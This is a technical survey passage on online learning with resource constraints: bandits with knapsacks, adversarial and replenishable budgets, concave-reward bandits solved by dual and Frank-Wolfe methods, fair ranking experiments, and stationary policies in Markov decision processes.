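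It remains to show that the total cost is close to B. The prices are updated by Hedge (also called multiplicative weights), a standard online learning method which guarantees that the total cost at prices y_t matches or exceeds the total use of any single resource, up to a small error. When play stops, the learner has used up the budget of at least one resource (possibly time), so the total cost is at least B minus a term of order √(B ln d) + m. The reward therefore falls short of OPT_LP by at most this term times OPT_LP/B.

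With noisy outcomes, the confidence bounds add two errors. The algorithm overestimates its total reward by an amount on the order of √(m·OPT) and underestimates its total use of a resource by an amount on the order of √(mB). Each unit of resource is worth about OPT/B in reward, so the second error reduces the reward by an amount on the order of OPT√(m/B).

### What the regret depends on

The total regret is therefore of order

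OPT√(m/B) + √(m·OPT),

up to logarithmic factors. Dividing by OPT gives the fraction of the best reward that the learner loses, √(m/B) + √(m/OPT). With 10 arms and a smallest budget of 1,000, the first term is 10%, and with a budget of 100,000 it is 1%. The smallest budget matters most because a scarce resource limits how much the learner can experiment. More arms mean more quantities to estimate. The number of resources enters only through a logarithm.

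If B and OPT both grow in proportion to T, regret per step is of order √(m/T), as in ordinary bandits. A bound in terms of T alone would be less useful. For example, a shop with 100 items, a million customers and prices of at most 1 can earn no more than 100, so a regret bound of 1,000 (the square root of a million) would be worthless.

No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove a lower bound of order OPT√(m/B) + √(m·OPT), or OPT if that is smaller, for all m, B and OPT with OPT ≥ m. The term √(m·OPT) comes from ordinary bandits. The other term comes from a problem where every pull earns 1. Each pull uses one unit of a resource with probability p, except on one arm, where the probability is slightly lower, p − ε.

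The budget lasts for about B/p pulls. It takes about p/ε² pulls to tell whether an arm's probability is p or p − ε, so testing all m arms takes about mp/ε² pulls. This exceeds B/p when ε/p is below about √(m/B). If ε/p is a small enough constant multiple of √(m/B), the learner is likely to exhaust the budget before it identifies the better arm, and in some version of the problem it loses a fraction of OPT on the order of √(m/B).

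Other algorithms also reach the primal-dual algorithm's rate. A second algorithm in the 2013 paper keeps a set of mixtures that could still be optimal and explores each arm as much as that set allows. Its bound is weaker when there are many resources, and the paper gives no implementation for one optimisation step. In 2014 Agrawal and Devanur showed that a simpler algorithm, which solves an optimistic version of the linear program at every step, achieves the same rate.

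The lower bound is for the worst problem with a given m, B and OPT. On a fixed problem, regret can grow much more slowly. *The Symmetry between Arms and Knapsacks* (2021) gives an algorithm whose regret is logarithmic in T, with a constant that depends on how clearly the optimal arms and the scarce resources differ from the others. The algorithm first identifies these arms and resources, then plays the optimal arms to use up the scarce resources, adjusting its choices to the amounts that remain.

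### Knapsacks against an adversary

All these guarantees assume that each arm's distribution stays fixed. Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues (2018) drop this assumption in *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks*, where an adversary chooses the rewards and resource use for every round before play begins. They compare the learner with the best fixed mixture of arms in hindsight.

The adversary can force regret proportional to T with one arm, the option to skip, and a budget of T/2. Each pull uses one unit of the budget and earns 1/2 in the first half of the run. In the second half, either all pulls earn 0 or all earn 1. If second-half pulls earn 0, the best mixture of pulling and skipping pulls in every round and earns T/4 before the budget runs out. If they earn 1, the best mixture pulls half the time and earns T/8 + T/4 = 3T/8.

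Suppose the learner spends α units in the first half. It earns α/2 if the second half pays nothing, and at most α/2 + (T/2 − α) = T/2 − α/2 if the second half pays 1. Its regret is at least T/4 − α/2 in the first case and α/2 − T/8 in the second. These bounds both equal T/16 at α = 3T/8, and any other α makes one of them larger. As in the counterexample of Mannor and colleagues, the learner has to decide how much to save before it knows what the savings will be worth.

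Since regret can't vanish, Immorlica and colleagues bound the competitive ratio, the benchmark's reward divided by the learner's. In this example no learner can guarantee a ratio below 5/4, up to a term that vanishes as T grows. A longer version of the example divides the run into T/B phases of B rounds each. The reward per pull rises from phase to phase and then drops to zero at a time the learner can't predict, which forces a ratio of about half the natural logarithm of T/B.

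Other benchmarks are less informative. The ratio can be at least T/B² against the best dynamic policy in hindsight when B is at most √T. It can be of order m against the best single arm, and a learner matches that ratio by choosing one arm at random and sticking with it.

Their algorithm is a game between two online learners. One chooses an arm and the other chooses a resource i. The arm player receives

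reward + 1 − (T₀/B) × (use of resource i),

and the resource player pays that amount, so it tries to pick the resource that the arm player overuses. With fixed distributions the algorithm sets T₀ = T, and its regret is of order (T/B)√(mT) up to logarithms. This matches the best rate when B and OPT are proportional to T, but is weaker for small budgets. Its advantage is that any bandit algorithm with a guarantee against an adversary can choose the arms.

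Against an adversary, T₀ is the total penalty for using up an entire budget. If a resource runs out, the resource player has imposed penalties of about T₀ in total. The arm player could have avoided all penalties by skipping every round, so low regret implies that its total reward is at least about T₀. If no resource runs out, the arm player's reward is at least about that of the best mixture minus the mixture's penalties. With d resources besides time, those penalties are at most dT₀, so the reward is at least about OPT − dT₀, where OPT now stands for the benchmark's reward. Choosing T₀ = OPT/(d + 1) guarantees a reward of about OPT/(d + 1) in both cases.

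The learner doesn't know OPT, so it guesses the order of magnitude at random. A guess within a constant factor has probability of order 1/log T, which accounts for the logarithm in the ratio. The final bound, which the journal version of *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (2022) carries, is

expected reward ≥ (OPT − √T) / (½(d + 1) ln T) − lower-order regret.

For one resource and T = 10,000, the denominator is about 9. A more elaborate algorithm achieves a ratio of order d log T with high probability, if B is larger than about mT^(3/4).

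According to *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks* (2022), Kesselheim and Singla (2020) reduced the dependence on d to log d, giving a ratio of order log d · log T. They also proved a matching lower bound.

According to Immorlica and colleagues, Castiglioni and colleagues (2022) removed the logarithm of T from the ratio, making it constant, when the budget B is proportional to T. They used a version of the same game that needs no guess. With the same settings, this version also matches the original game's regret when the distributions are fixed. Researchers call this a best-of-both-worlds guarantee because the learner doesn't have to be told which kind of environment it is in.

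These results require the learner to stop when a resource runs out. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026) lets the learner exceed the budget and bounds the excess. Here the learner sees information, such as a user profile, before each choice. Earlier work on this contextual problem assumed a budget proportional to T and a known amount of slack, but the new analysis allows any budget.

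### Budgets that refill

In the 2013 model, supplies only shrink. A warehouse can restock, and a battery can recharge. *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (2023) allows negative resource use, so that some actions restore the budget. It also has a best-of-both-worlds guarantee, and its prices can follow online gradient descent:

new price = max(0, old price + η × (use − ρ)),

where ρ is the budget per round and η is the step size. As long as the price stays above zero, it equals η times the overspending since it was last zero. Underspending lowers it again. The multiplicative update of 2013 never lowers a price, though a price can fall relative to the others.

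*Online Resource Allocation with Replenishable Budgets* (2026) assumes that the learner knows one action that adds at least β to every resource, whatever the circumstances. The paper contrasts this with general long-term constraints, where a learner may violate a constraint temporarily and make up for it later, but no single action is sure to offset the violations of all constraints at once.

### A budget that holds at every round

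A total budget lets the learner spend heavily at first and save later. A satellite that runs on solar power can't do this, because it can't use energy before its panels have produced it. Elumar, Tekin and Yağan (2025), in *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks*, study one resource with an allowance of b per round and require

total use in the first t rounds ≤ b·t, for every t.

This is a budget that starts at zero and gains b each round. "Anytime" here refers to the constraint, which must hold on every run, not just on average.

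SUAK, an algorithm by Elumar and colleagues, is designed to keep its resource use slightly below the limit, which builds up a reserve. An ordinary knapsack algorithm could instead skip any round in which a pull might break the limit, but without a reserve its resource use stays close to the limit and it has to skip often.

1. Skip if the total use so far plus 1 exceeds b·t, or if the trial pulls in step 2 have run ahead of their own allowance of b per round.
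2. If the data don't yet show whether some arm's mean cost is above or below b, pull that arm.
3. Otherwise solve the linear program with upper confidence bounds on rewards and lower confidence bounds on costs. The solution needs at most two arms, and when it needs two, one costs more than b and the other, which may be the option to skip, costs less.
4. If there are two arms, choose between them at random, with probabilities that steer total spending toward b·t minus a reserve of log t/ω². The number ω is smaller when some arm's cost is close to b, which makes the reserve larger.

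The reserve grows only logarithmically, so it reduces the reward only slightly. It can be this small because step 4 reacts to past spending. If the learner kept fixed probabilities, its total spending would drift from the target by order √t. Elumar and colleagues cite a theorem of Flajolet and Jaillet (2015) showing that such a learner loses reward of order √T even if it knows the optimal mixture, unless every arm has the same fixed cost.

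SUAK's total regret on a fixed problem is of order m log T, and the algorithm doesn't need to know T. The benchmark is the linear program with a total budget of b·T, which is a looser constraint than the learner faces. The leading term of the regret bound contains m log T/(δ³Δ), where δ is the smallest distance between an arm's mean cost and b, and Δ is the smallest gap in reward per round between the best mixture and a worse one that the linear program might select. If δ is 0.1, the factor 1/δ³ is 1,000, even if the arm that determines δ isn't in the best mixture. The guarantee doesn't apply if any arm's mean cost is exactly b.

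Kumar and Kleinberg (2022) had already proved logarithmic regret for a more general model with resources that can rise and fall. Their result also covers this problem, but their algorithm uses T and assumes a unique optimal solution.

Elumar and colleagues prove a lower bound of order m log T/Δ, but only for problems in which every arm has the same fixed cost below b. The constraint never binds in these problems, so the bound doesn't settle whether the factor 1/δ³ is necessary. In a simulation with eight arms and 2.5 million rounds, averaged over ten runs, SUAK overtook the skip-when-necessary version of an ordinary knapsack algorithm after about 1.4 million rounds. Until then, SUAK's early trial pulls had hurt its performance more than the reserve had helped.

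## Bandits with concave rewards over the average, from 2014

In the model of Agrawal and Devanur, each of m arms has a fixed but unknown distribution of outcome vectors with K coordinates between 0 and 1. The learner knows a concave, L-Lipschitz reward g and a convex set S. It must choose arms so that the average outcome V̄_T lies in S and g(V̄_T) is large. It therefore has two kinds of regret, the shortfall in g and the distance from V̄_T to S.

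Bandits with knapsacks are the special case in which the first coordinate is the reward, the others are resource use, g(w) = w₁, and S is the set of averages whose resource coordinates are at most B/T.

The benchmark is the best fixed mixture of arms whose mean outcome lies in S. The best mixture has mean outcome w*. If a scheme always ends with its average in S, its expected average also lies in S, because S is convex. Jensen's inequality then implies, as it does without constraints, that the scheme can't beat the benchmark in expectation. A fixed mixture is enough because each arm has the same distribution of outcomes at every step, whatever the learner did before, so only the number of plays of each arm matters.

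### The optimistic program

After each round the learner has a confidence interval for every arm's mean in every coordinate. With high probability, all the true means lie in their intervals throughout the run. The first algorithm gives each mixture p the highest score that any estimates within the intervals allow. It keeps a mixture as long as some estimates within the intervals put its mean outcome in S. Then it draws an arm from the remaining mixture with the highest score.

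The regret proof extends the one for ordinary bandits. Let u_t be the mean outcome of the mixture chosen in round t under its favourable estimates. The true means were among the permitted estimates, so the learner could have chosen the best mixture with its true mean outcome w*, and therefore g(u_t) ≥ g(w*) in every round. Since g is concave, the average ū_T of the u_t also satisfies g(ū_T) ≥ g(w*).

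It remains to compare ū_T with the actual average V̄_T. Noise in the outcomes and the random choice of arms each shift a coordinate's total by about √T. Errors in the estimates add about √(mT), the sum of the confidence radii of the arms played. Dividing by T and using the Lipschitz property gives

regret ≤ order of L‖1‖√(m/T), up to logarithms,

where ‖1‖ is the size of a vector of K ones. This is √K in Euclidean distance and 1 if distance means the largest coordinate difference. The same argument bounds the distance from V̄_T to S by ‖1‖√(m/T). With one outcome and g(w) = w, the bound reduces to the usual √(m/T), which no algorithm can improve by more than logarithmic factors.

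The learner can violate S slightly when S is a soft target, but not when it represents a budget that ends the run. For knapsacks, the learner therefore plans with a smaller budget of (1 − ε)B, where ε is about √(m/B) up to logarithmic factors. The real budget then lasts until T with high probability, and the learner loses about a fraction ε of the best reward. Optimistic programs of this kind are still used. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025) analyses one by separating the rounds in which the program identifies the constraints that bind at the optimum from the rounds in which it doesn't.

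The difficulty is computation, because each round requires solving a linear program for knapsacks and a convex program for general g and S. Agrawal and Devanur solve the convex program with the ellipsoid method, a general polynomial-time procedure that repeatedly cuts away part of the search region. Finding each cut takes another run of the same method. Their other two algorithms replace g by one of its tangent planes, so choosing an arm only requires comparing m numbers.

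### The dual algorithm

Suppose for now that there is a reward but no constraint set. The dual algorithm keeps a dual vector θ_t of size at most L, whose negative gives the current weights on the outcomes. Each round has three steps.

1. For each arm, form the optimistic estimate under these weights: the upper confidence bound for an outcome with positive weight and the lower bound for an outcome with negative weight.
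2. Play the arm with the highest weighted value. Call its vector of optimistic estimates x_t.
3. Pass the convex loss ℓ_t(θ) = g*(θ) − θ·x_t to an online convex optimisation method, which returns θ_{t+1}.

The proof shows that the best achievable score is below the online learner's average loss, and that the algorithm's score equals the lowest average loss in hindsight.

For the first part, the chosen arm has the highest weighted value under optimistic estimates, so no mixture of the true means has a higher one. In particular, −θ_t·x_t ≥ −θ_t·w*. Adding g*(θ_t) to both sides and using the Fenchel inequality g*(θ) − θ·w ≥ g(w) gives

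ℓ_t(θ_t) ≥ g*(θ_t) − θ_t·w* ≥ g(w*).

For the second part, let x̄_T be the average of the vectors x_t. The losses differ only in their linear terms, so averaging them replaces x_t by x̄_T. The Fenchel identity then gives

min over θ of (1/T) Σ ℓ_t(θ) = min over θ of g*(θ) − θ·x̄_T = g(x̄_T).

Subtracting yields

g(w*) − g(x̄_T) ≤ (1/T) [Σ ℓ_t(θ_t) − min over θ of Σ ℓ_t(θ)],

and the right-hand side is the online learner's regret per round. Replacing x̄_T by the observed average V̄_T costs another L‖1‖√(m/T) up to logarithms, for the same reasons as before. So the total regret per step is the statistical error of the optimistic program plus the regret of whatever online method sets the weights.

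With Euclidean distance and online gradient descent, the additional term is of order L√(K/T), which is no larger than the statistical error. If distance is measured by the largest coordinate difference, an algorithm related to Hedge reduces the additional term to L√(log K / T). The faster computation therefore increases the regret by only a constant factor.

Let y_t be the average outcome at which g(y) + θ_t·y is largest, which is the average for which the current weights would be right. Gradient descent changes the weights by η(y_t − x_t), so an outcome gains weight when the chosen arm produces less of it than y_t contains. Finding y_t can be hard for some rewards, and the third algorithm avoids having to do so.

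### Frank-Wolfe, by hand

The Frank-Wolfe version sets θ_t to minus the gradient of g at the running average x̄_{t−1}. It keeps the first two steps of the dual algorithm and doesn't need a separate online learner. In the 2014 version, the running average is over the optimistic estimates x_t, not the observed outcomes.

Take two arms that always produce (1, 0) and (0, 1), with targets of 0.8 and 0.4 for the two coordinates of the average. The learner can't meet both, because the coordinates sum to 1. Let

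g(w) = 1 − ½[max(0, 0.8 − w₁)² + max(0, 0.4 − w₂)²].

This is the smooth squared-shortfall reward, and the weight on each outcome is its current shortfall. The best mixture plays arm 1 in 70% of rounds, which leaves a shortfall of 0.1 in each coordinate and a score of 0.99. Suppose the learner already knows both arms and starts from the average (0, 0).

| Round | Weights on the two outcomes | Arm played | New average | g |
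|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.9200 |
| 2 | 0 and 0.4 | 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.9550 |
| 3 | 0.3 and 0 | 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | 0.9889 |
| 4 | 0.133 and 0.067 | 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.9875 |
| 5 | 0.05 and 0.15 | 2 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.9800 |
| 6 | 0.2 and 0 | 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | 0.9889 |

The score falls in rounds 4 and 5 because one play still changes the average a lot. After ten rounds the average is exactly (0.7, 0.3). From then on the rule plays arm 1 whenever its share is below 70%, so the share stays within about 1/t of the best value.

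If the learner doesn't know the arms, optimism again preserves the proof. The optimistic estimate x_t reaches at least as high on the current tangent plane as w* does, so the recursion for the Frank-Wolfe method applies to x̄_t. For a β-smooth g, the regret is at most of order

L‖1‖√(m/T) + βK log T / T,

up to logarithms in the first term. Here β measures smoothness in Euclidean distance. Agrawal and Devanur define it so that it already includes the factor K, and write the second term as β log T / T. For large T this term is negligible, and nearly all the regret comes from having to learn the arms.

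In the shortfall example, the dual and Frank-Wolfe algorithms are closely related. As long as neither weight reaches zero, a gradient step of size η sets each weight to (1 − η) times its old value plus η times the latest difference between target and outcome. Each weight is then a moving average of recent shortfalls, and with η = 1/t it becomes the plain average that Frank-Wolfe uses.

### Smoothing, and Blackwell's rule again

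The Frank-Wolfe bound requires a smooth g. Without smoothness the method can get stuck, as in the three-arm example with the smaller-coordinate score, where it never plays the arm that produces (0.6, 0.6). Agrawal and Devanur repair this with a smoothing technique of Yurii Nesterov's from 2005. They add a small penalty on the size of θ to the Fenchel identity:

ĝ(w) = min over ‖θ‖ ≤ L of g*(θ) + (η/2L)‖θ‖² − θ·w.

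Without the penalty, several dual vectors may attain the minimum, and the minimiser can jump as w changes. The penalty makes the minimiser unique and ensures that it moves by at most L/η times the change in w. The new function exceeds g by at most ηL/2.

In the three-arm example, the penalty makes the weights move gradually from one outcome to the other. For small η, the weight on outcome 1 is 1/2 + (w₂ − w₁)/(2η), clipped to [0, 1]. If the coordinates of the average differ by less than η/5, both weights are below 0.6, so arm 3 has the highest value. The learner plays arm 3 as soon as the average is balanced, and the average then stays balanced.

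A larger η makes ĝ smoother but a worse approximation to g. The approximation error is about ηL/2, and the error that shrinks with smoothing is about (KL/η)·log T / T. Setting η near √(K log T / T) balances the two, and the additional regret is then of order L√(K log T / T), comparable to that of the dual algorithm. The learner has to know T to choose this η.

When g is minus the distance to S, η affects only the length of the gradient of ĝ, which doesn't change the choice of arm. The smoothed algorithm is then Blackwell's rule with optimistic estimates in place of known outcome vectors, and it needs neither η nor T. The Frank-Wolfe proof gives a slightly weaker rate than Blackwell's because of the logarithm.

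When there is both a reward and a constraint set, the learner keeps one dual vector for each. Each round it solves a linear program with a single constraint, so it never needs to mix more than two arms. If it can also skip rounds, the program for knapsacks reduces to choosing the arm with the highest ratio of optimistic reward to optimistic resource use, weighted by the current dual vector for the constraints. This is the 2013 primal-dual rule of Badanidiyuru and colleagues, except that the 2014 algorithm sometimes skips a round to keep its estimated resource use on budget.

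### Choosing among policies

A website usually knows something about a visitor before it chooses what to show. The 2014 paper handles a simple case where each arm has n known features and its mean outcomes are linear in those features. The regret is then of order Ln‖1‖/√T, up to logarithmic factors, and doesn't depend on the number of arms.

Agrawal, Devanur and Li (2015), in *An efficient algorithm for contextual bandits with knapsacks*, allow any relationship between context and outcome. Contexts arrive independently from a fixed distribution, and the learner competes with the best mixture of policies from a finite set Π. Each policy maps a context to an arm. For concave rewards their bound is of order

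L‖1‖ · (√(m log(T|Π|)) + √(log K)) / √T.

The set enters only through its logarithm, so squaring the number of policies raises the leading term by at most a factor of √2.

The learner has to evaluate every policy but sees only the outcome of the arm it played. It estimates the outcomes of all the arms by dividing the observed outcome by the probability with which it chose that arm, and counting the others as zero. These estimates are right on average but very noisy for arms with low probability. The algorithm therefore looks for a mixture of policies that has low estimated regret and plays each promising policy's choices often enough to keep that policy's estimate reliable. It keeps each mixture for an epoch, which can last as long as all the earlier epochs together.

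Listing a huge set of policies is impractical, so the algorithm uses a subroutine that finds the best policy for any given scalar rewards. It calls this subroutine about K√(mT log |Π|) times, ignoring logarithmic factors. For contextual knapsacks, the algorithm resolved a question that Badanidiyuru, Langford and Slivkins left open in 2014, as their method had good regret but no efficient implementation.

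Agrawal and colleagues also show how to fold a constraint into the reward. Suppose the learner wants to maximise a concave, L-Lipschitz function h over averages in S, and has a good estimate of the best feasible value h*. It can then maximise

g(w) = min{h(w) − h*, −L · dist(w, S)}.

The best attainable value is 0, and if an average w has a value of at least −ε, then h(w) ≥ h* − ε and w is within distance ε/L of S. But the learner needs to know h* in advance.

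### Gradient steps on the mixture itself

*Multi-objective Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2017) studies one family of rewards, based on the generalised Gini index from the economics of inequality. The index sorts the K average costs from largest to smallest and adds them up with decreasing weights, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Shifting some cost from a worse-off objective to a better-off one lowers the index, provided the shift doesn't reverse their order. The negative of the index is a concave reward. Putting all the weight on the largest cost gives the worst-outcome criterion.

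Their algorithm doesn't use confidence bounds. It keeps a mixture p over the arms and, in each round, does the following.

1. Draw an arm from p and update that arm's average cost vector.
2. Compute the gradient of the estimated index with respect to p.
3. Take a gradient step of size η_t, which shrinks like 1/√t, and return to the nearest mixture that gives every arm probability at least η_t/m.

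The minimum probability forces exploration. Without it, a few bad early outcomes could drive an arm's probability to zero and leave its estimate wrong forever. It forces only about √T plays in total, too few to estimate every arm accurately. The proof still works because the learner has good estimates of the arms it plays often, and the arms it seldom plays contribute little to the average.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

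2L√(6K · ln³(8KmT²/δ) / T)

once T is large enough. The number of arms appears only in the logarithm, which seems to contradict the √(m/T) lower bound. It doesn't, because "large enough" depends on the problem. The threshold in the proof grows with the fourth power of LmK²/s, where s measures how steeply the index rises away from the best mixtures. The lower bound, by contrast, chooses the hardest problem for each T.

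In simulations with 5 or 20 arms and 5 or 10 objectives, Busa-Fekete and colleagues compared this algorithm with one that solves a linear program for the best mixture in every round. The linear programming algorithm did better in roughly the first 5,000 rounds of the harder problems, but needed much more computation. They also simulated a battery control problem with 12 objectives, where the arms were strategies for balancing the charge, temperature and ageing of the cells. Over 100 runs, both algorithms learned mixtures that did much better than any single strategy.

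*Concave Statistical Utility Maximization Bandits via Influence-Function Gradients* (2026) applies gradient steps on the mixture to a broader objective, a concave function of the whole long-run distribution of a scalar reward. If the reward takes finitely many values, this is again a concave reward over average outcomes, since each outcome can be a vector with a 1 for the reward that occurred and zeros elsewhere. The influence function measures how much the objective changes when a given reward becomes slightly more frequent, so it serves as the gradient. With step sizes proportional to 1/√t, which don't require knowing T, total regret is at most a term of order √T plus the accumulated bias in the estimated gradients.

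### When regret can shrink like 1/T

The bounds so far shrink like 1/√T, although the hand-worked example approached its best score much faster. Berthet and Perchet (2017) asked in *Fast Rates for Bandit Optimization with Upper-Confidence Frank-Wolfe* when a learner that doesn't know the arms can also converge faster. In their problem, the loss is an unknown convex function of the proportions in which the learner has played the arms, and playing arm i improves the learner's estimate of the i-th coordinate of the gradient. This problem overlaps with the 2014 model, but neither is a special case of the other.

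One of the paper's examples is estimating the means of m sources whose standard deviations σᵢ are unknown. If pᵢ is the share of samples taken from source i, the total variance of the estimates is proportional to Σ σᵢ²/pᵢ. With standard deviations of 1 and 3, equal shares give 2 + 18 = 20, while shares of 1/4 and 3/4 give 4 + 12 = 16. The learner has to estimate the standard deviations while it samples.

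Berthet and Perchet's algorithm subtracts a confidence radius from each gradient coordinate and plays the arm with the lowest result. For any smooth convex loss, its regret is of order √(m log T / T), and they identify two situations where it shrinks faster.

If playing a single arm is optimal and every other arm has a strictly larger gradient coordinate than that arm at the optimum, regret is of order log T / T. This generalises the known result for ordinary bandits in which the best arm is better than the others by a fixed gap.

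The other situation is a strongly convex loss whose best mixture uses every arm and lies at distance r from the boundary of the set of mixtures. Let h be the current gap to the best loss. The tangent plane at the current mixture then predicts an achievable improvement of at least r√(2μh), where μ measures the curvature. When h is small, √h is much larger than h, so the algorithm makes far more progress than in the general case. Progress and estimation error balance when r√(2μh) is about the size of the confidence radius. Since the learner plays every arm a fixed fraction of the time, the radius is about √(log T / T), and h is about its square, log T / T. The theorem gives an upper bound of order log²T / T.

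The constants in this bound grow at least like m⁵, because r is at most 1/m, while the best known lower bound in the paper is of order m²/T. Berthet and Perchet leave the true dependence open. They also show that if playing an arm reveals a different arm's gradient coordinate, no algorithm can guarantee a rate better than 1/T^(2/3), even with three arms and a strongly convex loss.

Fast rates also depend on computing the score from the proportions of plays. The 2014 model instead uses the noisy outcomes of one run, and noise alone typically moves their average by about 1/√T. The score then moves by a similar amount, unless the gradient of g is close to zero at the best average.

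### Any bandit algorithm, and fair rankings

With a continuous range of contexts, there are infinitely many policies and no practical way to search through mixtures of them. Do, Dohmatob and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual bandits with concave rewards, and an application to fair ranking*, avoid this search by applying Frank-Wolfe to the average outcomes instead. The mean outcomes that policies can achieve form a convex set. The learner doesn't know this set, but Frank-Wolfe only needs its best point for the current linear weights. The policy that achieves this point takes the best action under those weights in each context, so the learner can choose an action for each visitor as they arrive, without representing a policy.

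This turns every round into an ordinary contextual bandit problem with the scalar reward

∇g(V̄_{t−1})·V_t.

Let Reg be the total regret of a bandit algorithm on these scalar rewards, and let R be the largest distance between possible outcome vectors. For a β-smooth g, Do and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ [Reg + LR√(2T ln(1/δ)) + ½βR² ln(eT)] / T.

The first term is the loss from learning, the second comes from the random arrival of contexts, and the third is the usual Frank-Wolfe error. Any scalar algorithm with Reg of order √T therefore gives a concave-reward algorithm with regret of order 1/√T. The scalar algorithm has to work with changing weights, since these depend on the history.

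Earlier Frank-Wolfe methods for bandits all relied on upper confidence bounds. The reduction also works with SquareCB, which gives every arm except the current best a probability that shrinks the further its estimated reward falls below the best arm's. For non-smooth rewards, Do and colleagues smooth g less over time, so the learner doesn't need to know T, which the 2014 version required.

Their main application is a recommender system that ranks n items for each user. The outcome vector records which items the user saw, along with the number of items the user liked. One possible reward is average user satisfaction minus a multiple of the inequality in exposure between items. At each step the algorithm gives every item the score

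(weight on satisfaction) × (optimistic estimate that the user likes it) + (weight on its exposure),

and shows the items with the highest scores in order. An item that users have seen too rarely gets a bonus, which shrinks as its exposure catches up. Sorting is optimal whenever users pay less attention to lower positions, so the learner doesn't need to know how quickly attention falls. With d features per item and k visible positions, regret is of order dk log T / √T for smooth rewards.

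Do and colleagues tested this on data from the music service Last.fm. They took the 50 most active users and the 50 most popular artists, fitted a model of which users like which artists, and simulated clicks from it. Each ranking had 10 positions, and they repeated every simulation with 10 random seeds. The comparison included a ranking algorithm with no fairness term, one that reduces the exploration bonus of over-exposed items, and FairLearn, which guarantees each item a minimum frequency.

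The new algorithm reached the highest values of the combined reward. The algorithm with the modified exploration bonus also did well for the first 10,000 rounds but then declined, because its rule isn't designed to reach any particular trade-off. After 5 million rounds, the new algorithm gave users more satisfaction than FairLearn at every level of inequality, and it could eliminate inequality with little loss in user satisfaction. It also had better trade-offs than FairLearn after a million rounds of a larger simulation with about 1,900 users and 2,500 artists.

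The advantage was less clear on a separate task with the generalised Gini index, 50 arms and either 5 or 20 objectives. The SquareCB version performed about as well as MOLinCB, an existing gradient method without a regret guarantee. Both converged after about 100 rounds, and the task needed little exploration.

In the Last.fm simulation, the chance of a click is exactly linear in the features the learner sees, as the algorithm's theory assumes. Users also arrive at random, regardless of what the system showed before. If recommendations changed which users came back or what they wanted next, each context would depend on earlier actions and the reduction would no longer apply.

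## Why a stationary policy can fall short in a Markov decision process

When useful actions are available only in different states, the learner may lose reward each time it travels between those states. A stationary policy can't time these trips because it chooses actions using only the current state, not how long ago the last trip was. Whether this lowers the achievable reward depends on the reward function and on which states policies can reach.

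### When a stationary policy is enough

With a scalar reward, some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal in a finite process. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* cites Howard (1960) for discounted sums, and the same holds for long-run averages. The result for averages follows from occupancy measures. An occupancy measure x gives the long-run fraction x(s, a) of steps in which the learner takes action a in state s. The possible measures form a polytope, and each corner is the measure of a deterministic policy that stays in one recurrent class. Some corner is optimal for a scalar reward because its average is linear in x, but a concave reward can have its maximum away from the corners.

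White showed in 1982 that deterministic stationary policies can fall short when outcomes have more than one coordinate. The survey's version of his example has one state and three actions, which produce the outcomes (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With only one state, a deterministic stationary policy repeats the same action forever. Alternating between the first two actions averages (1.5, 1.5), which beats (1, 1) in both coordinates. If each step's outcome counts γ times as much as the one before, alternating still beats the third action in both coordinates when γ > 1/2. A learner who may randomise doesn't need to alternate, because choosing between the first two actions with a fair coin at each step gives the same long-run average. But the survey notes that randomising can be unacceptable, for instance when a policy determines a patient's treatment.

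Randomised stationary policies suffice in every unichain process, where each stationary policy has a single recurrent class. Cheung credits this result to Altman (1999). Given the best occupancy measure x, the policy takes action a in state s with probability

x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b),

and does anything in states where x is zero. The state frequencies in x are a stationary distribution of the resulting Markov chain, meaning that one more step leaves them unchanged. A chain with one recurrent class has only one stationary distribution, so the policy's long-run frequencies equal x from any starting state.

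*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Ross, 1989) proves that in a unichain process with K constraints on average costs, some optimal stationary policy randomises in at most K states. The proof uses the fact that a corner solution of the linear program has at most K more positive entries than visited states. The same argument applies to a concave reward of K outcomes, since the policy only has to match the K coordinates of the best average.

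Discounted problems don't need a unichain assumption if g is applied to the expected discounted outcomes. The equations for discounted frequencies include the starting state and have exactly one solution for each stationary policy, even one with several recurrent classes.

When g is applied to the total of a single short run, the learner can score higher by taking into account what it has already collected. In an example from the survey, the score is the smaller coordinate of the total, and the learner arrives at a state with either (5, 0) or (3, 3). It then chooses between (4, 4) and (0, 5). After (5, 0), the better choice is (0, 5), which gives a score of 5 instead of 4. After (3, 3), the better choice is (4, 4), which gives 7 instead of 3. In a long unichain run this advantage fades, because the outcomes of a stationary policy average out.

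### The best occupancy measure as a benchmark

Cheung assumes only that the process is communicating, which means that for any two states some policy leads from one to the other. Every unichain process is also communicating, apart from any states that are transient under all policies, but the converse fails because a communicating process may, under some policies, settle in different sets of states depending on where it starts. The diameter D, which the learner doesn't know, is the largest expected travel time between two states under the fastest policy for that trip.

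The benchmark is the value of a convex program over occupancy measures:

maximise g(Σ v(s, a) x(s, a))

subject to

- Σ_a x(s, a) = Σ_{s′,a′} p(s|s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s,
- Σ x(s, a) = 1 and x(s, a) ≥ 0.

The first constraint requires the learner to enter and leave each state equally often. In any run, the numbers of entries and exits for a state differ by at most one, so every policy satisfies the constraint in the long run. We call the program's value opt. With a single state, the constraint always holds and opt is the score of the best mixture of arms.

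Cheung proves that for every policy, including policies that use the whole history,

E[g(V̄_T)] ≤ opt + 2L‖1‖D/T,

where ‖1‖ is again the size of a vector of K ones. The proof uses the Fenchel dual. For any dual vector θ, g(w) ≤ g*(θ) − θ·w, so the learner's score is at most g*(θ) plus its average scalar reward −θ·V_t. By the minimax theorem there is a θ for which the best long-run scalar reward φ satisfies g*(θ) + φ = opt.

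It remains to bound how far a learner can exceed φ in T steps. Linear programming duality assigns each state a number γ(s), which measures the head start that a learner gets from being there. For every state and action,

−θ·v(s, a) + Σ_{s′} p(s′|s, a) γ(s′) ≤ φ + γ(s).

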